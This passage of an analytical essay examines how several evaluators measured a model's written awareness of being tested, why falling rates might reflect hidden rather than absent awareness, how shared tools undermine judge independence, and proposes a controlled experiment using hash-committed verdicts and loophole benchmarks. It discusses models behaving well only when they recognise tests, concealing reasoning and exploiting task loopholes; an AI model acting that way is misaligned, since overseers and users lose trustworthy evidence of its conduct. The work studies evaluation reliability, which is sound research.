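If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the company, the institute and the nonprofit could all reach the same wrong verdict, and independence would not prevent this.

Three organisations checked GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, graded or monitored, and their results differed. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored somewhat more than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. AISI's figures for Sol were 3.2 per cent in one test and 9 per cent in another.

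Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since a model can think about its grade without deciding that the situation is artificial. A falling rate could also mean either that the model notices tests less often, or that it still notices them but no longer writes this down. Sol was slightly better than GPT-5.5 at controlling its written reasoning when told to, which makes the second possibility harder to dismiss.

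METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it meant that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour and was willing to report it. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8 per cent on Gray Swan's tracker could be very good news or a bad sign, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

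OpenAI's best answer so far is to test models on real work instead of invented tasks. It takes past conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and checks what it does. OpenAI found almost no reasoning about grading in these replays, but they aren't perfectly realistic. When an AI judge was shown a real coding session and a replay and asked to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42 per cent of the time. It would have done so 50 per cent of the time if it could not tell them apart.

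This gives insiders an important advantage, because only the developer has millions of real conversations to replay. An outside evaluator could use the method only by working inside the company or getting data from it, and users' privacy limits how much the company can share.

### What agreement and disagreement can tell us

Suppose two judges each detect 60 per cent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16 dangerous models in 100. If they use the same tests, prompts and software, they may miss the same 40, in which case the second judge increases confidence without detecting any more dangerous models.

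Real judges are only partly independent. Shanghai AI Laboratory used AISI's testing software, and AISI's leaders include people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The security company Irregular ran the same hacking test for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so a flaw in it would affect all four companies' reports. Agreement is stronger evidence when the judges used different methods or wanted different answers, as CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory did.

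When judges disagree, a reader should check whether they tested the same version, with the same safeguards, tools and computing budget, before suspecting bias. A model's name is not enough to identify the version. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna while the July versions stayed in use in some products, and it had to tell them apart by month. Small discrepancies can appear even when the name and the tester are the same. OpenAI's system card says GPT-5.5 finished AISI's simulated company network in two of ten attempts, while AISI says three.

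### An experiment that would isolate the judge

None of the four comparisons can show how much a verdict depends on who gives it. An experiment could, if it held everything else constant. A developer would give one fixed version of a model to its own safety team, a government institute and at least two nonprofits. They would all have the same access, tools, computing budget and deadline, and follow the same written protocol.

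Each team would then register its verdict before seeing anyone else's. It could do this by publishing a hash of the verdict, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone check later that it hasn't changed. Anthropic has already used this method for software flaws, when Carlini and colleagues published a hash of each secret report. If a team never released the document matching its hash, readers would know that something was missing.

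The teams would need some cases with known answers, or the experiment would show that they differed without showing who was right. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds deliberate loopholes into its tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model uses one. Organisers could mix records of runs where a model used a loophole with records of honest work and ask every team to judge them all, as in the study of forensic experts.

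An experiment comparing outside teams with insiders would need more than one model. If outside teams report 80 per cent of bad findings and insiders report 60 per cent, each group would have to judge about 80 bad cases for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, according to a standard calculation. Judging that many cases is impossible with whole models but practical with records of individual runs. The experiment would also need several teams of each kind, since one unusually strict nonprofit could otherwise make all nonprofits look strict.

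Equal access would also remove the main advantage of insiders, so a second round should let each team use its normal access. If the company's team did worse than the outsiders in the first round but better in the second, its knowledge would be making up for its bias. The teams would know that they were in an experiment and might judge more carefully than usual. Organisers could reduce this effect by mixing the test cases into routine work over several months, with the teams' agreement in advance.
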